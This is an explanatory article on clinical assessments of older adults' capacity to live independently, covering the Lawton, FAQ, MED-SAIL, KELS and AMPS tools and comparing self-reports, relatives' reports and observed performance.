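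The Lawton Instrumental Activities of Daily Living Scale, which M. Powell Lawton and Elaine Brody published in 1969, is probably the best-known questionnaire. It covers eight activities: using the telephone, shopping, preparing food, housekeeping, laundry, transport, managing medicines and handling money. For each activity, the person chooses the description that best matches the most they can do, and scores 1 or 0.

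How much help a person can have and still get the point varies between activities. Merck Manuals' *Lawton Instrumental Activities of Daily Living Scale* gives 1 point for money both to people who handle all their own finances and to people who buy small everyday items but need help with banking and large purchases. The medicines item is stricter, giving 0 to someone who takes tablets correctly once another person has sorted them into doses.

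The result also depends on who answers. Suppose a nurse had gone through the scale with Mrs Carter, the patient who struggled with the kettle, and then with her daughter. Mrs Carter would probably have got the point for food based on her own answers, but she would have got 0 for both food and medicines based on her daughter's.

In the traditional scoring, women can reach 8 but men only 5, because men get no points for preparing food, housekeeping or laundry. A widower could therefore get a perfect score without anyone asking whether he can cook. Some clinics now score everyone out of 8. One is the clinic in Lyon where Dauphinot, Boublay and colleagues tested whether nurses could use the scale by telephone (*Comparison of Instrumental Activities of Daily Living assessment*, 2020).

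The nurses interviewed the caregivers of 292 memory-clinic patients twice, about a month apart, once by telephone and once in person. The calls lasted seven minutes on average. Total scores agreed well (ICC 0.91), but the answers on single activities were less stable. The two interviews matched for only 75% of patients on handling money (kappa 0.47) and for 87% on preparing food. Caregivers reported by telephone but not in person that 31 patients could prepare food, and did the reverse for only eight. In total, 75 patients could prepare food according to the telephone interviews, and 52 according to the in-person interviews.

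The same caregiver answered both times in 97% of cases. Nobody watched the patients cook, so the study can't show which answer was more accurate. For a family worried about the stove, the difference between 75 and 52 matters more than the ICC for the total.

The Functional Activities Questionnaire (FAQ) covers ten activities, some of which demand more memory and planning, such as assembling tax papers, remembering appointments and travelling outside the neighbourhood. One item covers heating water, making coffee and turning off the stove. A relative usually rates the patient, though patients can rate themselves. Each activity scores 0 if the patient does it normally, 1 if they have difficulty but manage alone, 2 if they need help, and 3 if they depend on someone else to do it. Totals run from 0 to 30, and clinicians commonly treat 9 or more as a sign of impairment.

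The FAQ's finer scale picks up problems that the Lawton scale misses. A man who still pays his own bills, but now takes all afternoon to do it, keeps his Lawton point and scores 1 on the FAQ. For an activity the person never did, the relative gives 0 if the person could do it now and 1 if they would have difficulty. Never having cooked therefore doesn't count as decline, but the relative has to guess about something they have never seen.

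Patients and relatives both make mistakes about what the patient can do. *Mild cognitive impairment and deficits in instrumental activities of daily living* (Jekel, Damian and colleagues, 2015) reviews 37 studies of people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline that falls short of dementia. It cites several studies in which these patients overestimated their abilities, and one that found no such lack of awareness. Relatives can overestimate or underestimate the patient's abilities, and some don't know enough to answer.

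Of the 37 studies, 15 used only relatives' answers and six used only the patients' own. In three others, relatives rated the patients while the healthy comparison group rated themselves, so some of the difference between the groups there may come from who was answering.

Consistent answers don't rule out such errors. *Validation of the Spanish version of the Lawton IADL Scale* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 among 1,965 people aged 65 or over who had broken a hip or wrist in a fall. Alpha measures how closely the answers to different items go together, and its maximum is 1. But someone who overstates their ability to shop will probably overstate their ability to cook and clean too, which also raises alpha.

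The list of activities is more than 50 years old, and Jekel and colleagues recommend adding everyday technology to new scales. A 2022 study of 300 older Chinese people, *Information Communication Technology as Instrumental Activities of Daily Living for Aging-in-Place*, tested a scale that includes such technology. The scale distinguished groups already known to differ in independence with high overall accuracy, which is easier than predicting who will have problems later.

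### Asking what the person would do

Most people rarely face emergencies, so a questionnaire about ordinary weeks provides little information about how they would respond to one. An interviewer can instead describe an emergency and ask what the person would do. Banner Alzheimer's Institute (2023) gives families a checklist for a relative with dementia who lives alone, under the heading "What would you do if the house was on fire?"

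Making and Executing Decisions for Safe and Independent Living (MED-SAIL) is a short screening interview. The interviewer describes everyday problems, asks how the person would deal with them, and scores the answers. The problem, patient and marking scheme in the following example are invented and do not come from the MED-SAIL form.

Mrs Lund is 82 and lives alone. The interviewer asks her to imagine that her heating stops working on a freezing evening. Each part of her answer can earn 2 marks, or 1 if it is incomplete or needs a prompt.

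| What the interviewer looks for | Mrs Lund's answer | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | The boiler has broken and the house will get cold | 2 |
| Finding possible solutions | She could ring her son; after a prompt, she adds a neighbour | 1 |
| Foreseeing the consequences of doing nothing | She would put on another cardigan | 0 |
| Choosing a solution and saying how to carry it out | She would ring her son, whose number is on a card by the telephone | 2 |

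She gets 5 out of 8. The 0 is the most informative mark, because she knows the house will get cold but doesn't see that this could endanger her. A therapist couldn't safely test for this by turning off an 82-year-old's heating overnight.

Mrs Lund's full marks for her plan are less reliable. The plan will fail if her son has changed his number, and the interviewer can't know this without ringing it. She might also answer well in a warm office and then, on the night, forget where she keeps the card.

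In *Making and executing decisions for safe and independent living (MED-SAIL)*, Mills, Regev and colleagues (2014) tested the interview on 49 older adults living in the community who had come to a hospital's outpatient geriatrics clinic for a comprehensive capacity assessment. MED-SAIL scores distinguished people classified as having no capacity from those classified as having partial or full capacity with an AUC of 0.864.

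That is a good result from a small sample. Mills and colleagues also report that the interview ranked 60.5 pairs the wrong way round, counting each tie as half. With an AUC of 0.864, these make up 13.6% of all pairs, so there must have been about 445 pairs. The only split of the 49 people that fits is 12 and 37 (12 × 37 = 444). The published 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.84 to 0.99. That looks too optimistic with only 12 people in one group. A standard approximation puts the lower end between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on which group was smaller.

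The result also may not hold as well where MED-SAIL is meant to be used. Mills and colleagues intend it to help community health and social services decide whom to refer for a full evaluation, but everyone in this sample had already been referred. In a group with fewer impaired people, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

Scores on the MED-SAIL interview had a correlation of 0.57 with the Independent Living Scales, a longer test of the knowledge and skills needed to live alone, and of 0.44 with a measure of instrumental activities of daily living (IADL). Squaring these correlations shows that the interview shares about a third of its variation with the first measure and about a fifth with the second, so a clinician could not use it as a substitute for either.

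*Validation of the MEDSAIL Tool to Screen for Capacity* (Mills, Kunik and colleagues, 2020), the second study, was even smaller, with 24 residents of a nursing home for American veterans. A research assistant gave each resident the MED-SAIL interview, and a geriatric psychiatrist separately interviewed them about their capacity. The correlation between the two assessments was 0.88.

This agreement is strong, but both tests are interviews, so a resident who talks well but cooks dangerously could do well in both. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not hear or speak, or who was too cognitively impaired to complete the study. Answers within a scenario were acceptably consistent, with an alpha of about 0.70 or more, for five of the seven scenarios. Mills and colleagues suggest writing scenarios specifically for nursing homes, which seems sensible because a resident may not have dealt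 with a household repair for years.

Occupational therapists in Israel have a similar test of spoken practical judgement. In *Pilot validation of a verbal practical judgement assessment (VPJ)*, Zilbershlag (2023) gave it to 27 independent older adults and 23 who attended a day centre and had some cognitive or functional decline. The groups scored differently, and scores were related to those on standard assessments. But a therapist can usually tell these groups apart without a test, and the difficult cases are people who still live independently but may not be safe.

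### Combining questions with tasks: the KELS

The Kohlman Evaluation of Living Skills (KELS) has 17 items in five areas: self-care, safety and health, money, getting around and using the telephone, and work and leisure. The assessor tests some items by asking questions and others by watching the person do a task. For example, the assessor might ask how often the person washes, then hand over a utility bill and watch them work out how to pay it. To test awareness of danger, the assessor shows the person pictures of household situations.

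Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Kohlman Evaluation of Living Skills* gives the scoring rules from the second edition. Each item on which the person needs assistance adds 1 point, except in the work and leisure area, where it adds half a point. A total of 5.5 or less means the person can live independently, and 6 or more means they need help to live in the community. The evaluation takes 30 to 45 minutes, any health professional can give it, and the kit costs $99 to $140.

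Cooking is not one of the five areas in the KELS, and the equipment list doesn't include a pan, so someone can pass without the assessor seeing them cook. They can also pass while needing assistance with five one-point items, even if one of those is recognising danger in the pictures.

The evaluation also works badly for people who have been in hospital for more than a month, because their finances, transport and work will have changed. This seriously limits its use in discharge decisions, since the patients whose return home is most doubtful often have long stays.

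In an Israeli study, average scores were higher in groups that already had more support. The average was 1.9 for 34 people living in the community, 4.4 for 44 in sheltered housing, and 10.3 for 14 who attended day care. The standard deviation in sheltered housing was 3.9, so many residents must have scored well below the average and others far above the cut-off.

The largest comparison with other tests comes from Burnett, Dyer and Naik (2009), who gave the KELS to 200 older adults in Texas. Half had come to the attention of adult protective services, the public agencies that investigate abuse and neglect of vulnerable adults, and the other half were a comparison group from the community. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab lists the correlations, which cover 192 of the participants. The table omits their signs.

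| Compared with KELS scores | Everyone | Comparison group | Protective services group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Interview, a test of executive function | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Drawing a clock from memory | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Mini-Mental State Examination | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Physical performance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Symptoms of depression | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

KELS scores were most closely related to executive function and hardly related to leg strength (a correlation of 0.07 across all participants). That pattern fits a test of planning and managing a household, though only 50 people took the Executive Interview and the clock test, which measure executive function.

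### Why agreement between tests is weak evidence of safety

Even if KELS scores correlate with executive function, and poor executive function leads to accidents, KELS scores may not predict accidents. Two correlations imply a third only when they are very strong.

Suppose KELS scores have a correlation of 0.7 with a test of executive function, and that test has a correlation of 0.3 with later harm. If r₁ and r₂ are these two correlations, the correlation between KELS scores and harm can lie anywhere in the range

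r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

which here runs from about −0.47 to 0.89. So knowing that the two tests agree leaves almost everything open. Even a negative value is possible in practice. If people with bad scores get carers while people with good scores go home alone, the second group could have more accidents.

Two tests can also agree because they share a weakness. Poor hearing lowers a person's score on any test that depends on spoken questions, and a confident talker may do well on all of them. The 0.88 between MED-SAIL and the psychiatrist's interview could partly reflect such shared weaknesses. Watching the same 24 residents make lunch would have been a more independent check, although it would not have shown who later came to harm.

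Comparing scores with what was happening in people's homes gives more relevant evidence. Pickens and colleagues (2006) gave the KELS to 50 older people who were neglecting themselves and 50 matched people from the community. Half of the self-neglecting group failed, compared with 30% of the community group, so a fail identified self-neglect with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 70%.

Those figures would be of little use to a social worker. If 100 out of 1,000 older people were neglecting themselves, the KELS would correctly flag 50 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the others, so only about 16% of the flags would be right. The self-neglect also came before the test, so the study shows that some people in trouble fail the KELS, but not that failing it predicts trouble. Two early studies that followed patients after discharge got opposite results.

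Naik and colleagues (2008) also compared 200 people and found an average KELS score of 5.9 in the self-neglect group and 4.3 in the comparison group. These averages fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, but the two groups overlapped a great deal, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.2. The ages match those in Burnett, Dyer and Naik's paper to the decimal, so both papers probably describe the same people.

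### What an interview can cover, and what it assumes

Interviews need few resources, so clinicians can use them with people who would never get a kitchen assessment. A nurse can complete the Lawton scale by telephone in minutes, and a research assistant gave MED-SAIL in the nursing home. Interviews also cover more of a person's life. A daughter may know that the patient has missed three gas bills, which a therapist wouldn't learn from watching the patient make lunch successfully.

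Asking is also the only practical way to learn a person's reasons, which matter when clinicians judge capacity. An observer who sees that a woman has left her back door unlocked cannot tell whether she forgot to lock it or chose not to so that her neighbour could get in if she fell.

HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education website, describes a patient, Mr A, who acknowledged his memory problems but refused the round-the-clock care that his assessors recommended. The team used the health and safety part of the Independent Living Scales to assess his capacity to make decisions about looking after himself. An article in SGIM Forum, the newsletter of the American Society of General Internal Medicine, says doctors should also ask what makes a home a home for the patient, which a cooking score doesn't show.

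Interview-based tests depend on accurate answers. People who don't recognise their own difficulties can sincerely give wrong ones, as when a man who forgot to eat tells the interviewer that he had lunch. A patient who knows that the answers will affect whether she goes home also has a good reason not to mention a burnt saucepan, and her exhausted husband may have a reason to overstate her problems.

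Stefanacci warns in *History-Taking in the Older Adult* that interviews with older patients often take longer, that poor hearing or sight can interfere, and that the clinician may need several sources of information. An interviewer who speaks too quietly may mistake a hearing problem for poor judgement.

An interviewer who asks what someone would do about a problem also has to assume that the person would recognise the problem without being told. When an interviewer asks Mrs Lund what she would do if she smelled gas, she only has to think of an answer. At home she would have to notice the smell while the television was on, realise that it was gas, and remember what to do before she lit the stove.

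## When a person's answers and actions disagree, which should be believed?

Clinicians can usually judge whether someone can do a task better by watching them do it than by asking, especially if dementia or a brain injury has affected the person's insight. But asking is usually better for finding out what happens on days when no assessor is there, particularly if the clinician can ask someone who sees the person often. The research can seem to favour watching more strongly than this, partly because many researchers treat the observed performance as the truth and count every disagreement as an error in the answer.

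### How far apart the answers are

Figueredo and Jacob-Filho (2018), in *Comparison between subjective and objective evaluations of self-care performance in elderly inpatients*, compared three ratings of self-care ability for 55 patients, with an average age of 80, on a Brazilian geriatric ward. Within two days of admission, each patient and their carer separately rated whether the patient could do 19 tasks alone, with help or not at all. A rater used the same scale to judge the patient on simulated tasks. The table shows how many of the 55 patients were rated able to do a task alone by patients, carers and raters.

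| Task | Patient's own answer | Carer's answer | Rater's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe nose with a tissue | 54 | 55 | 53 |
| Turn a light switch on and off | 53 | 54 | 43 |
| Turn a key in a lock | 52 | 49 | 42 |
| Make a phone call | 45 | 42 | 32 |
| Manage medicines | 43 | 37 | 35 |
| Handle money | 48 | 42 | 42 |
| Shop | 45 | 37 | 39 |

On all 19 tasks, more patients called themselves independent than the rater judged to be. Carers were more optimistic than the rater on 17 of the tasks. For medicines, money and shopping, carers agreed with the rater somewhat better than patients did, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.61 for carers and 0.36 to 0.54 for patients. Matching totals can hide disagreement. Carers and the rater each judged that 42 of the 55 patients could handle money alone, but they gave different ratings to about nine patients.

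Some of these gaps may not be mistakes. Oddly, 53 people said they could work a light switch, but only 43 did it unaided. Someone who has just come into hospital may be weak or feverish, and may answer by describing life at home a week earlier, while the rater describes what they can do now. The patient and the rater could then both be right. The paper doesn't explain how patients on a ward showed that they could shop.

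A second comparison uses the Everyday Problems Test, which asks people to solve problems about meals, medicines, bills and similar matters. Jekel and colleagues report that its scores correlated at 0.67 with direct observation of older adults doing everyday tasks, but at only 0.23 with the adults' own reports. The test therefore shares about 45% of its variation with observed performance and about 5% with self-report.

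The correlation with self-report was higher for people with dementia, at 0.36, which is surprising if dementia makes people worse judges of themselves. One possible reason is that they differ more from one another in ability, which makes a correlation easier to detect even when many individual answers are wrong.

People's reports that they have difficulty can also be more reliable than their reports that they have none. *The Discrepancy between Subjective and Objective Evaluations of Cognitive and Functional Ability*, a systematic review of research on schizophrenia, describes a study by Olsson and colleagues that compared people's ratings of themselves with a short performance test of everyday skills. By that test, 56% judged themselves accurately, 38% overestimated their functioning and 6% underestimated it. The accurate group included people who were unimpaired (24% of the sample) and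 people who were impaired and knew it (32%).

Those figures are more useful to a clinician when grouped by what people said. In a group of 100, 62 would say they functioned well, but 38 of those 62 would be impaired on the test. The remaining 38 people would report impairment, and 32 of them would be impaired on the test. So people who reported impairment were right 84% of the time, while those who said they functioned well were right only 39% of the time. Because 70% of the sample was impaired, both percentages would change in a healthier group. It still seems sensible to take "I can't manage the bills any more" more seriously than "I manage fine", since people have fewer reasons to say the first if it isn't true.

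### How mood affects the answer

Depression is an exception, because it can lead people to report more trouble than an assessor sees. *Instrumental Activities of Daily Living by Subjective and Objective Measures* (Numbers, Jang and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 385 people in Sydney aged 76 to 99. None had dementia, but 150 had mild cognitive impairment. Each person answered 25 questions about everyday difficulties, and a friend or relative answered the same questions about them. Each person also spent about 15 minutes on nine practical tasks, such as sorting a week's medicines, making a phone call and counting money.

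The three measures hardly agreed. The absolute correlations were 0.15 between self-report and the practical test, 0.19 between self-report and the relative's report, and 0.29 between the relative's report and the test. One reason may be that most people reported almost no difficulty. Self-reports averaged 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, which leaves little variation to correlate with the other measures.

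After allowing for age, sex, education, health and cognition, depression and personality explained a further 22.4% of the variation in self-reports, 7.5% in relatives' reports and 0.5% in practical test scores. The 0.5% could easily have been chance. People reported more difficulty if they had more depressive symptoms, were more prone to worry, or were less organised and self-disciplined. Few of them can have been seriously depressed, since the average depression score was 1.4 and the usual threshold for concern is 5.

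Numbers and colleagues prefer performance tests because they think people with depressive symptoms over-report their difficulties. But accurate reports would also fit the data. A man with low mood may make soup competently when a researcher asks him to, then eat nothing when he is alone because he can't face cooking. The test would correctly show that he can cook, even though he is also right to say he has trouble feeding himself. A daughter arranging his meals needs to know both.

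Their second reason for preferring the test is that it was more closely related to cognition, which by itself accounted for about 22% of the variation in test scores but less than 4% in either kind of report. This is weaker support than it looks, because the test resembles a cognitive test. People follow an assessor's instructions against the clock, and one of the nine items requires them to recall the tasks they have just done. Jekel and colleagues list another performance test, the Texas Functional Living Scale, whose scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the Mini-Mental State Examination. A performance test that closely related to a shorter test of memory and orientation may add little information about how someone manages in their own kitchen.

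### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Some people can describe the right action and still not take it. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox, or the knowing-doing dissociation, because it can follow damage to the frontal lobes, the parts of the brain most closely associated with executive function. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case, an accountant called EVR. After surgeons removed tissue from both of his frontal lobes, he could no longer do his job properly, and even fairly simple tasks took him hours, yet his IQ was still over 130 and he scored well on tests of executive function.

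Melanie George and Sam Gilbert brought the paradox to wider attention in 2018 with a paper on assessments under the Mental Capacity Act. In an article for The Conversation, they describe a woman with a significant brain injury who persuaded several professionals that she could live alone safely. She could not make her own meals or remember to take the medication that kept her alive, and she died at home soon afterwards.

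They argue that the assessment gives the person the support they need to sound competent, and that this support ends when the assessment does. An interviewer handles what the EFPT calls initiation by raising the problem, then keeps to one subject and waits for a reply. The person only has to reason aloud, and frontal damage can leave language and verbal reasoning intact.

The same argument applies, less strongly, to a kitchen test. A therapist who puts oats on a table and says "please make the oatmeal" has also chosen the goal and when to start. EVR's good scores suggest that a highly structured test can miss the problem even if it involves more than conversation. Tests that leave more decisions to the person, such as the Cooking Task, which involves making a cake and an omelette, should detect it better.

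Researchers haven't settled why this gap between knowledge and action occurs. *A translational cross-modal control-cost framework for executive breakdown*, a theory paper from August 2026, applies the idea well beyond frontal injuries, for example to a person with Parkinson's disease who can list the movements needed to get out of a chair but stays seated. According to the paper, no existing framework explains in one quantitative account why knowledge and action diverge or predicts when they will.

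There is also less evidence for the paradox than its reputation suggests. Newstead and colleagues screened more than 20,000 search results and found 28 relevant documents. Seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000, and only three were empirical studies. Position papers tended to cite earlier position papers, sometimes by the same people, and much of the public coverage traced back to George and Gilbert's 2018 paper. Newstead and colleagues worry that policymakers will treat such opinions as evidence. Enfield Council's *Executive Capacity 7 Minute Briefing* quotes the 2018 paper's warning that ignoring the paradox can be disastrous for patients.

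Cases like EVR's show that the gap exists, but not how common it is. George and Gilbert say that nobody knows exactly, though they suspect it affects more people than one might imagine. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study across three jurisdictions, psychiatrists described patients who could "talk a good game" but did not follow through, typically people with alcohol-related brain damage or certain dementias. These reports are a good reason to check for the problem, but they don't justify assuming that an articulate patient with a brain injury must have it.

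### Explaining, then demonstrating

In *Conceptual Challenges and Practical Approaches to Screening Capacity for Self-Care and Protection*, Naik, Teal and colleagues (2008) distinguish the capacity to make a decision from the capacity to carry it out. They point out that doctors and courts were relying on tools designed to assess only the capacity to decide. They argue that an assessor should ask the person to explain how they would deal with a task and then to demonstrate it.

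Suppose a therapist asks a patient, Mr Osei, how he takes his tablets. He correctly says that he takes two white ones with breakfast and a yellow one at night. But when the therapist hands him the bottles and an empty pill organiser, he puts yellow tablets in every morning slot. He would have passed if the therapist had only interviewed him. If the therapist had skipped the interview and only watched him fill the organiser, they might have spent an hour teaching him a routine he already knew. Since he knows it, a pharmacy that fills the organiser for him may solve the problem.

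Conversely, a woman who has lost much of her speech after a stroke might fail the explanation and then sort every tablet correctly, so judging her by an interview alone would be unfair.

A demonstration on request still doesn't show whether Mr Osei will remember his tablets tomorrow. A stricter test would be to leave the filled organiser on the table at breakfast, say nothing, and see what he does. Some parts of living alone can't be staged. MED-SAIL's full name includes both making and executing decisions, but the interviewer doesn't watch the person carry out a plan, and it is hard to see how they could for a gas leak or a broken boiler.

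Professional bodies and practitioners have recommended looking at what a person does as well as what they say. In 2018, neuropsychologists writing for the British Psychological Society asked for capacity assessments to include evidence, such as an occupational therapist's results and the family's views, of how the person manages important everyday tasks. Elkana (2024), in *Navigating the "frontal lobe paradox"*, proposes adding real-life tasks to neuropsychological assessments. Cameron and Codling, in *When mental capacity assessments must delve beneath what people say*, argue that some assessments under the Mental Capacity Act have to explore whether the person can carry the decision through. They point to the Act's phrase "material time", the time when the person must be able to decide. An office may be the wrong place to assess someone who makes a sensible plan there but loses track of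 it when a pan starts smoking.

### What a person can do and what they do

An observed task shows what someone can do on one day with an assessor present. The World Health Organization's classification of functioning separates this capacity from performance, which is what the person does in their own surroundings. *Disparity between capacity and performance in the International Classification of Functioning* (2025) compared the two in older adults. In domestic life, 20.6% had a moderate or severe disability when measured by capacity, and 42.1% when measured by performance. If those figures are typical, a test of ability alone would miss about half of the people who have substantial trouble running a household.

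Someone might have many reasons for not doing a task they can do. The stove may be broken, the person may be in pain, or a husband may always have done the cooking. This isn't always a problem, since a widow who can cook but eats at her daughter's every evening is still being fed.

Hartle and Charchat-Fichman (2021), in *Mild cognitive impairment history and current procedures in low- and middle-income countries*, note that an unfamiliar setting and the presence of an evaluator can both affect performance, and that performance tests give different results from monitoring people in real life. These conditions could make performance worse or better. One person might get flustered in a strange kitchen and drop the pan, while another might concentrate harder than she does at home because she knows she could lose her flat.

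A single test can also miss change from day to day. The National Academies' *Measuring Functional Capacity and Work Requirements* (1999), a workshop summary, criticizes US disability assessments because they took place at one moment and so implied that the person's condition was static. Self-report can fill in some of what is missing. The National Academies' *Functional Assessment for Adults with Disabilities* (2019) says it can capture pain, fatigue, anxiety and whatever interrupts a person's regular activity. A person's sense of their own well-being may also help predict harm.

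More consistent answers, though usually preferred, may not be more accurate. Lee, Mathiowetz and Tourangeau, in *Perceptions of Disability*, compared people's reports about themselves with reports by proxies, who answered on their behalf, in two rounds of interviews. The proxies' answers were more consistent, which Lee and colleagues think is because people describing themselves draw on more changeable information. A woman with arthritis who reported trouble cooking in January and none in June may have been right both times, while her son gave the same answer twice because he was describing her in general.

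Rare events are the strongest reason to ask someone who sees the person often. Suppose a man leaves a burner on after one meal in 30, and that each meal is independent of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once in n meals is

1 − (29/30)ⁿ

A single kitchen assessment has about a 3% chance of revealing the lapse. Five assessments, which few hospitals could afford, would raise the chance to 16%. A wife who is there for 90 meals has a 95% chance of seeing it. She may not remember or report it, but the therapist very probably never saw it.

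That advantage depends on how much contact the friend or relative has with the person. The Sydney study required only an hour a week, and the average was about six hours. A son who visits on Sunday afternoons may never see his father cook, and may be confident that his father uses the stove safely only because he hasn't noticed a problem during his visits.

### Is performance the gold standard?

Figueredo and Jacob-Filho call observed performance the gold standard, the measure against which researchers should judge other measures. Their study did not test that claim. To support calling their own performance test a gold standard, they cite a paper about a different test, the Glittre-ADL test.

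Other researchers have also treated observed performance as the standard. *Comparison of subjective ratings of function with observed functional ability*, from 1991, judged ratings by patients, relatives and doctors against performance tests. Rogers, Holm and colleagues (2003) compared four methods of assessing disability and, according to their paper's title, used performance in the home as the criterion. This is a better criterion than performance on a ward, because people use their own kettle and cupboards. But they are still performing for an assessor, so nerves or extra effort can affect the result, and the test can miss rare events. Any study of this kind counts a disagreement as an error in the report, so a wife who says that her husband leaves the gas on is counted as wrong if he turns it off during the test.

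Choosing to believe answers or actions can change whether a doctor's judgement counts as correct. *Functional assessment of older patients in the emergency department* tested doctors' judgements against the answers of patients or others who knew them. When a doctor thought that a patient had trouble dressing, the answers confirmed it only 47% of the time. Watching the patients get dressed might have shown that some of the unconfirmed judgements were right.

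West, Rubin and colleagues (1997) described the idea that performance tests reflect what people do at home as an "underlying assumption", and set out to check it by comparing tasks in the clinic with tasks at home. Twardzik, Schrack and colleagues note that standardizing the test environment makes scores comparable but may also remove the stairs or bad lighting that cause people trouble at home.

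If an assessor sees that Mrs Carter can't work out how full the kettle should be, no answer can overturn that evidence, at least about that day. Trusting observation over answers is more doubtful when the person succeeds, because the therapist then has to infer from one good performance that the others will be good too. Researchers can settle which source is better by comparing each with an independent outcome, such as whether the person later comes to harm.

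### Whom to believe about what

The best source depends on the question, and each source has circumstances in which a clinician should doubt it.

| What the clinician wants to know | Best place to start | When to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Can she do this task at all? | Watch her do it | She is acutely ill, or the kitchen and equipment are strange to her |
| Does she do it regularly? | Ask someone who is often there at the time | They are exhausted, depressed or rarely present |
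| Does something go wrong once a month? | Ask the same person, and look for burnt pans or unpaid bills | She lives alone and has few visitors |
| Why has she stopped cooking? | Ask her | She doesn't recognise that she has stopped |
| What would she do in an emergency? | Ask her, then have her demonstrate any safe part, such as making the phone call | She answers well but has a history of not following through |

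Which to believe depends as much on the person's condition as on the question asked. When someone with dementia or a frontal brain injury claims to be coping, an assessor needs to check, most directly by watching them do the task. If someone with depression reports not coping, the assessor needs to ask whether the difficulty lies in the task or in getting started. For mental health conditions that fluctuate, *Aligning metrics with meaning* (2025) notes that a clinician or relative who knows the patient well often has more insight than the patient does. Someone with arthritis and a clear mind can probably describe her own bad days better than anyone else can.

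A wrong answer about an emergency is more informative than a right one. Someone who can't say what to do about a smell of gas is unlikely to respond correctly to a real leak, unless the difficulty is with speech or hearing. But even a person who gives the right answer may never notice the smell.

When the sources still conflict, several psychiatrists in *Difficult Capacity Cases* recommend finding out how the person manages in real life, then asking them about that evidence in an interview, often more than once. A patient told about the burnt pans may say she now uses only the microwave, which the clinician can check. If she instead insists that no pans were burnt, she may be unable to take the risk into account.

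The psychiatrists also compare people with how they used to be. One patient with Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that damages the brain, had always been meticulous but began making reckless decisions about fire safety at home. The change suggested that the patient had lost the capacity to decide where to live. The same behaviour would have been harder to interpret in someone who had been careless with candles for 50 years.

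## Do the scores predict who needs help and who comes to harm?

Scores on the main tests predict fairly well how much help a therapist thinks someone needs. They predict less well who will later come to harm, and the evidence on harm comes from much smaller studies.

The two outcomes need separate treatment, because someone who needs a lot of help, and gets it, may never have an accident.

### AMPS scores and therapists' judgements of need

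The largest study of need, *Utilizing the Assessment of Motor and Process Skills Ability Measures* (Merritt, 2007), analysed records of 64,466 people aged 16 or over. The records came from the international database of AMPS, the test in which a therapist rates 36 small actions during two familiar tasks. The project began after colleagues asked Merritt and other occupational therapists how accurately they predicted patients' needs, and the therapists realised they had little evidence except their own experience.

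Therapists had judged 10,458 people in the database able to live independently in the community, 23,679 in need of minimal help or supervision, and the other 30,329 in need of moderate to maximal help. Merritt tested how well the AMPS scores separated these groups and proposed a cut-off score for each distinction.

| Distinction | Motor AUC | Process AUC | Motor cut-off | Process cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
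| Independent, or needs any help | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.50 logits | 1.10 logits |
| Needs moderate to maximal help, or less than that | 0.74 | 0.82 | 1.00 logit | 0.70 logits |

For the process cut-off of 0.70, Merritt reports a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.69, with a score above the cut-off as the positive result. If needing substantial help is treated as the positive result instead, the two figures swap, so the cut-off flags about 69% of the people who need that much help and passes 79% of the others. The motor cut-off of 1.00 flags 66% of those who need substantial help and passes 70% of the others.

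Of the 27,776 people who scored below 0.70 on the process scale, 74% needed moderate to maximal help, compared with 47% of the whole sample. By subtraction, about 27% of those who scored 0.70 or higher also needed that much help. The score therefore helps predict who needs help, but a person who passes still has a substantial chance of needing moderate to maximal help.

The cut-off for independence, a score of 1.10, is less informative than it first appears. Of the people who scored below it, 94% needed at least some help, but so did 84% of the whole sample. The counts imply that about 63% of the people who scored at or above 1.10 also needed some help, so a therapist who took such a score as proof of independence would have been wrong more often than right. This is largely because most people who see an occupational therapist already have difficulties. In a healthier group, a score of 1.10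 or more would indicate independence more reliably.

Merritt calls the range between the two cut-offs a risk zone. On the process scale, it runs from 0.70 to 1.10 logits. People in the zone should, in theory, need minimal help, but only 33% of the people who needed minimal help scored there. They made up about half of the people in the zone.

Combining the two scales improves predictions for people who are independent and people with the greatest need. When a person's motor and process scores indicated the same level of need, the prediction was right for 90% of the first group and 88% of the second. But the scales agreed for only 48% of the sample, and even when they agreed, the prediction was right for only 22% of the people who needed minimal help. A test would be most useful for this group, since it is obvious without 36 ratings that someone who can't dress himself needs a carer. A score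 in the risk zone is a good reason to find out more about how someone manages at home, but it doesn't show how much help to arrange.

Accuracy also varied with diagnosis. The process scale was usually better than the motor scale, which was poor for people with psychiatric conditions. The motor scale did better for people with medical or musculoskeletal conditions, which makes sense, because someone with a bad shoulder may know how to cook a stew but be unable to lift the pot.

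Merritt set the cut-offs to avoid passing people who need help, reasoning that failing people who don't need it is a less serious error. If a patient goes home with more help than necessary, a visiting therapist can notice and stop the visits. That reasoning doesn't extend to placing someone in a nursing home.

### Is the judgement of need independent of the test?

The therapist who scored the AMPS tasks also judged how much help the patient needed. The therapist recorded that judgement before the computer calculated the scores, so they couldn't copy the result. But they had just watched the patient do the tasks, and the AMPS manual allows them to base the judgement on that observation, along with interviews, reports from other staff and what they know about the patient's home.

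If a patient has slept badly and makes a mess of a sandwich she would normally manage, the therapist gives her low ratings and may also conclude that she needs more help than she does. The score and the judgement then agree because both are wrong in the same way. Some of the process scale's AUC of 0.82 must come from this kind of agreement, but the data aren't enough to tell how much. The score and the judgement also come from the same assessment, so the study doesn't test whether a score predicts what happens after the patient goes home.

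Nobody had formally evaluated the reliability of these judgements of need either. Merritt describes some therapists who rate a patient as independent without recognising that the patient can stay at home only because a spouse helps, and others who assume that someone who lives alone must be managing everything. Merritt had worked with many older people who lived alone but couldn't safely clean the bath or mop the floor.

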